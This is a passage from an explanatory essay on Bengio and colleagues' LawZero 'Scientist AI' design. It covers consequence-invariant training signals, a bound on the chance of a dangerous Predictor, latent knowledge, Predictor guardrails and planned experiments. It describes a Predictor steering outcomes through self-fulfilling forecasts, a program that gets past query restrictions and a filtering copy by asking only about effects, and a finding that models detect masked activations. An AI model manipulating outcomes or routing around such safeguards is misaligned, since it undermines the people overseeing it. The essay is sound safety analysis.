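| Training signal | What it depends on | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the question, chain and answer under a frozen model | Stored text and the chain | No |
| A verifier's comparison with a stored answer | Stored text and the chain | No |
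| Software tests in a sealed environment | What the program does there | No, if it can't affect anything outside |
| A frozen model of what human raters like | Predicted reactions to the answer | Yes |
| Users' ratings after release | Actual reactions to the answer | Yes |
| Choosing the saved version that makes the fewest errors after release | Events that its answers may have influenced | Yes |

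A frozen reward still breaks the rule if it ranks answers by their effects on people, as the model of human raters does.

The rule could also be hard for a company to follow. Bengio and colleagues say that the results of deployment must not influence which future Predictors are selected. Taken literally, this would prevent a company from dropping a version because customers disliked it. But they allow observations made after release to enter a later dataset as ordinary records.

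Hu and colleagues' reward follows the rule, but it would still favor the healing ingredient in the eczema example. Consequence invariance addresses the incentive to influence the world, and contextualization addresses the problem of confusing what is true with what a text says.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance as a mathematical symmetry. Training must not favor one Predictor over another if they differ only by a swap of future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent. In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes that forecast the true probability. A Predictor could therefore influence which way the number moves without losing accuracy.

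If the Predictor treats left and right symmetrically, any pull toward +10 must come with an equal pull toward −10, so it can't steer the number toward +10 from every position. But it could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They also acknowledge that this requirement is hard to test by observing a system's behavior.

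### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove the following bound:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor at step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

We would find $R_{\text{shell}}$ by grouping randomly initialized Predictors by loss and taking the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that share. The proof is short, so the safety argument depends mostly on both numbers being small.

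Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages for harm. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any particular mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

Bengio and colleagues intend this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's mistakes often share a cause. If five independent flaws were enough to produce all 10,000 errors, the share would be $10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion. That is still small, but training would have to multiply it by far less to make a dangerous Predictor likely. They acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that a proposed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too low by finding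 many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the design safe.

### Information that never becomes a statement

The design still faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to help because it must state its reasons in words, and the Predictor must assign a probability to each one. When the Predictor averages over the Explainer's statements, they are part of the calculation, unlike a justification written after the answer.

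But the Predictor receives the query's context as well as the statements, so it could give the same answer regardless of the truth values it sampled. Hu and colleagues' scoring model can similarly ignore a chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues reply that the loss penalizes inconsistent probabilities, including when an argument doesn't support its conclusion. They accept that this solution is only partial, because some of the network's internal representations may have no equivalent in language.

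In Bengio's view, the Predictor can be safe even if it sometimes answers "unknown" when its network contains enough information to settle the question. With enough data and computation, its confident answers should be reliable, and people can treat uncertainty as a reason not to act. This guarantee holds only in the limit, so after any finite amount of training, the Predictor could still be confidently wrong about some questions.

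### A predictor inside an agent

A system that only outputs probabilities can still be used to choose actions. For example, a program could generate a thousand emails, use the system to estimate how likely each one is to persuade its recipient to send money, and send the one with the highest estimate.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest restricting the public to factual queries and blocking questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. The email program might get around both restrictions by asking only about the effects of sending a message. They also propose using a second copy of the system to block queries that are likely to cause harm. This safeguard would depend on how well the second copy recognized the danger.

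Bengio and colleagues accept that a system containing the Predictor can be an agent even if the Predictor isn't one. They want separate code that people can inspect to make the system's decisions, with the Predictor acting as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates how much that answer would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the user receives no prediction.

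Answers that seem safe individually could be dangerous together. Suppose each of 100 answers adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm of the odds of a harm, and that these effects add up. A harm with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 69%. Bengio and colleagues note that a limit on each answer doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole deployment. Their argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

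### What LawZero has built and tested

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no complete algorithm. One difficulty is deciding which statements count as facts. They limit factual observations to direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements, yet their own example of a fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which astronomers concluded from many measurements. Similarly, LawZero's account treats "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although Bengio and colleagues classify communicated scientific theories as communication acts.

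Recording a fact as someone's claim only makes it weaker evidence. Recording a false claim as a fact is worse, because its posterior probability becomes 1 and no other evidence can lower it. This is a good reason for Bengio and colleagues' policy of treating most sources as communication acts by default.

LawZero doesn't appear to have published an experiment that tests contextualization or the combination of Explainer and Predictor. Its research page lists one experimental paper, which found that language models can detect when researchers mask their internal activations or add noise to them. The page omits *Safety from Honesty*, so it may also omit experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way and plan to test each component at increasing scales. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for this purpose, but reported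 no results.

A first experiment could use an invented world in which researchers know every fact. They could generate articles from sources of varying reliability, including many that repeat the same myth, and train a small Predictor on a contextualized version of those articles. A successful Predictor would give the myth a low probability when it is written in factual syntax, but would still predict which sources would repeat it. The researchers could then add more copies of the myth. If the probability of the factual version rose with each copy, the Predictor would be treating repetition as evidence of truth.
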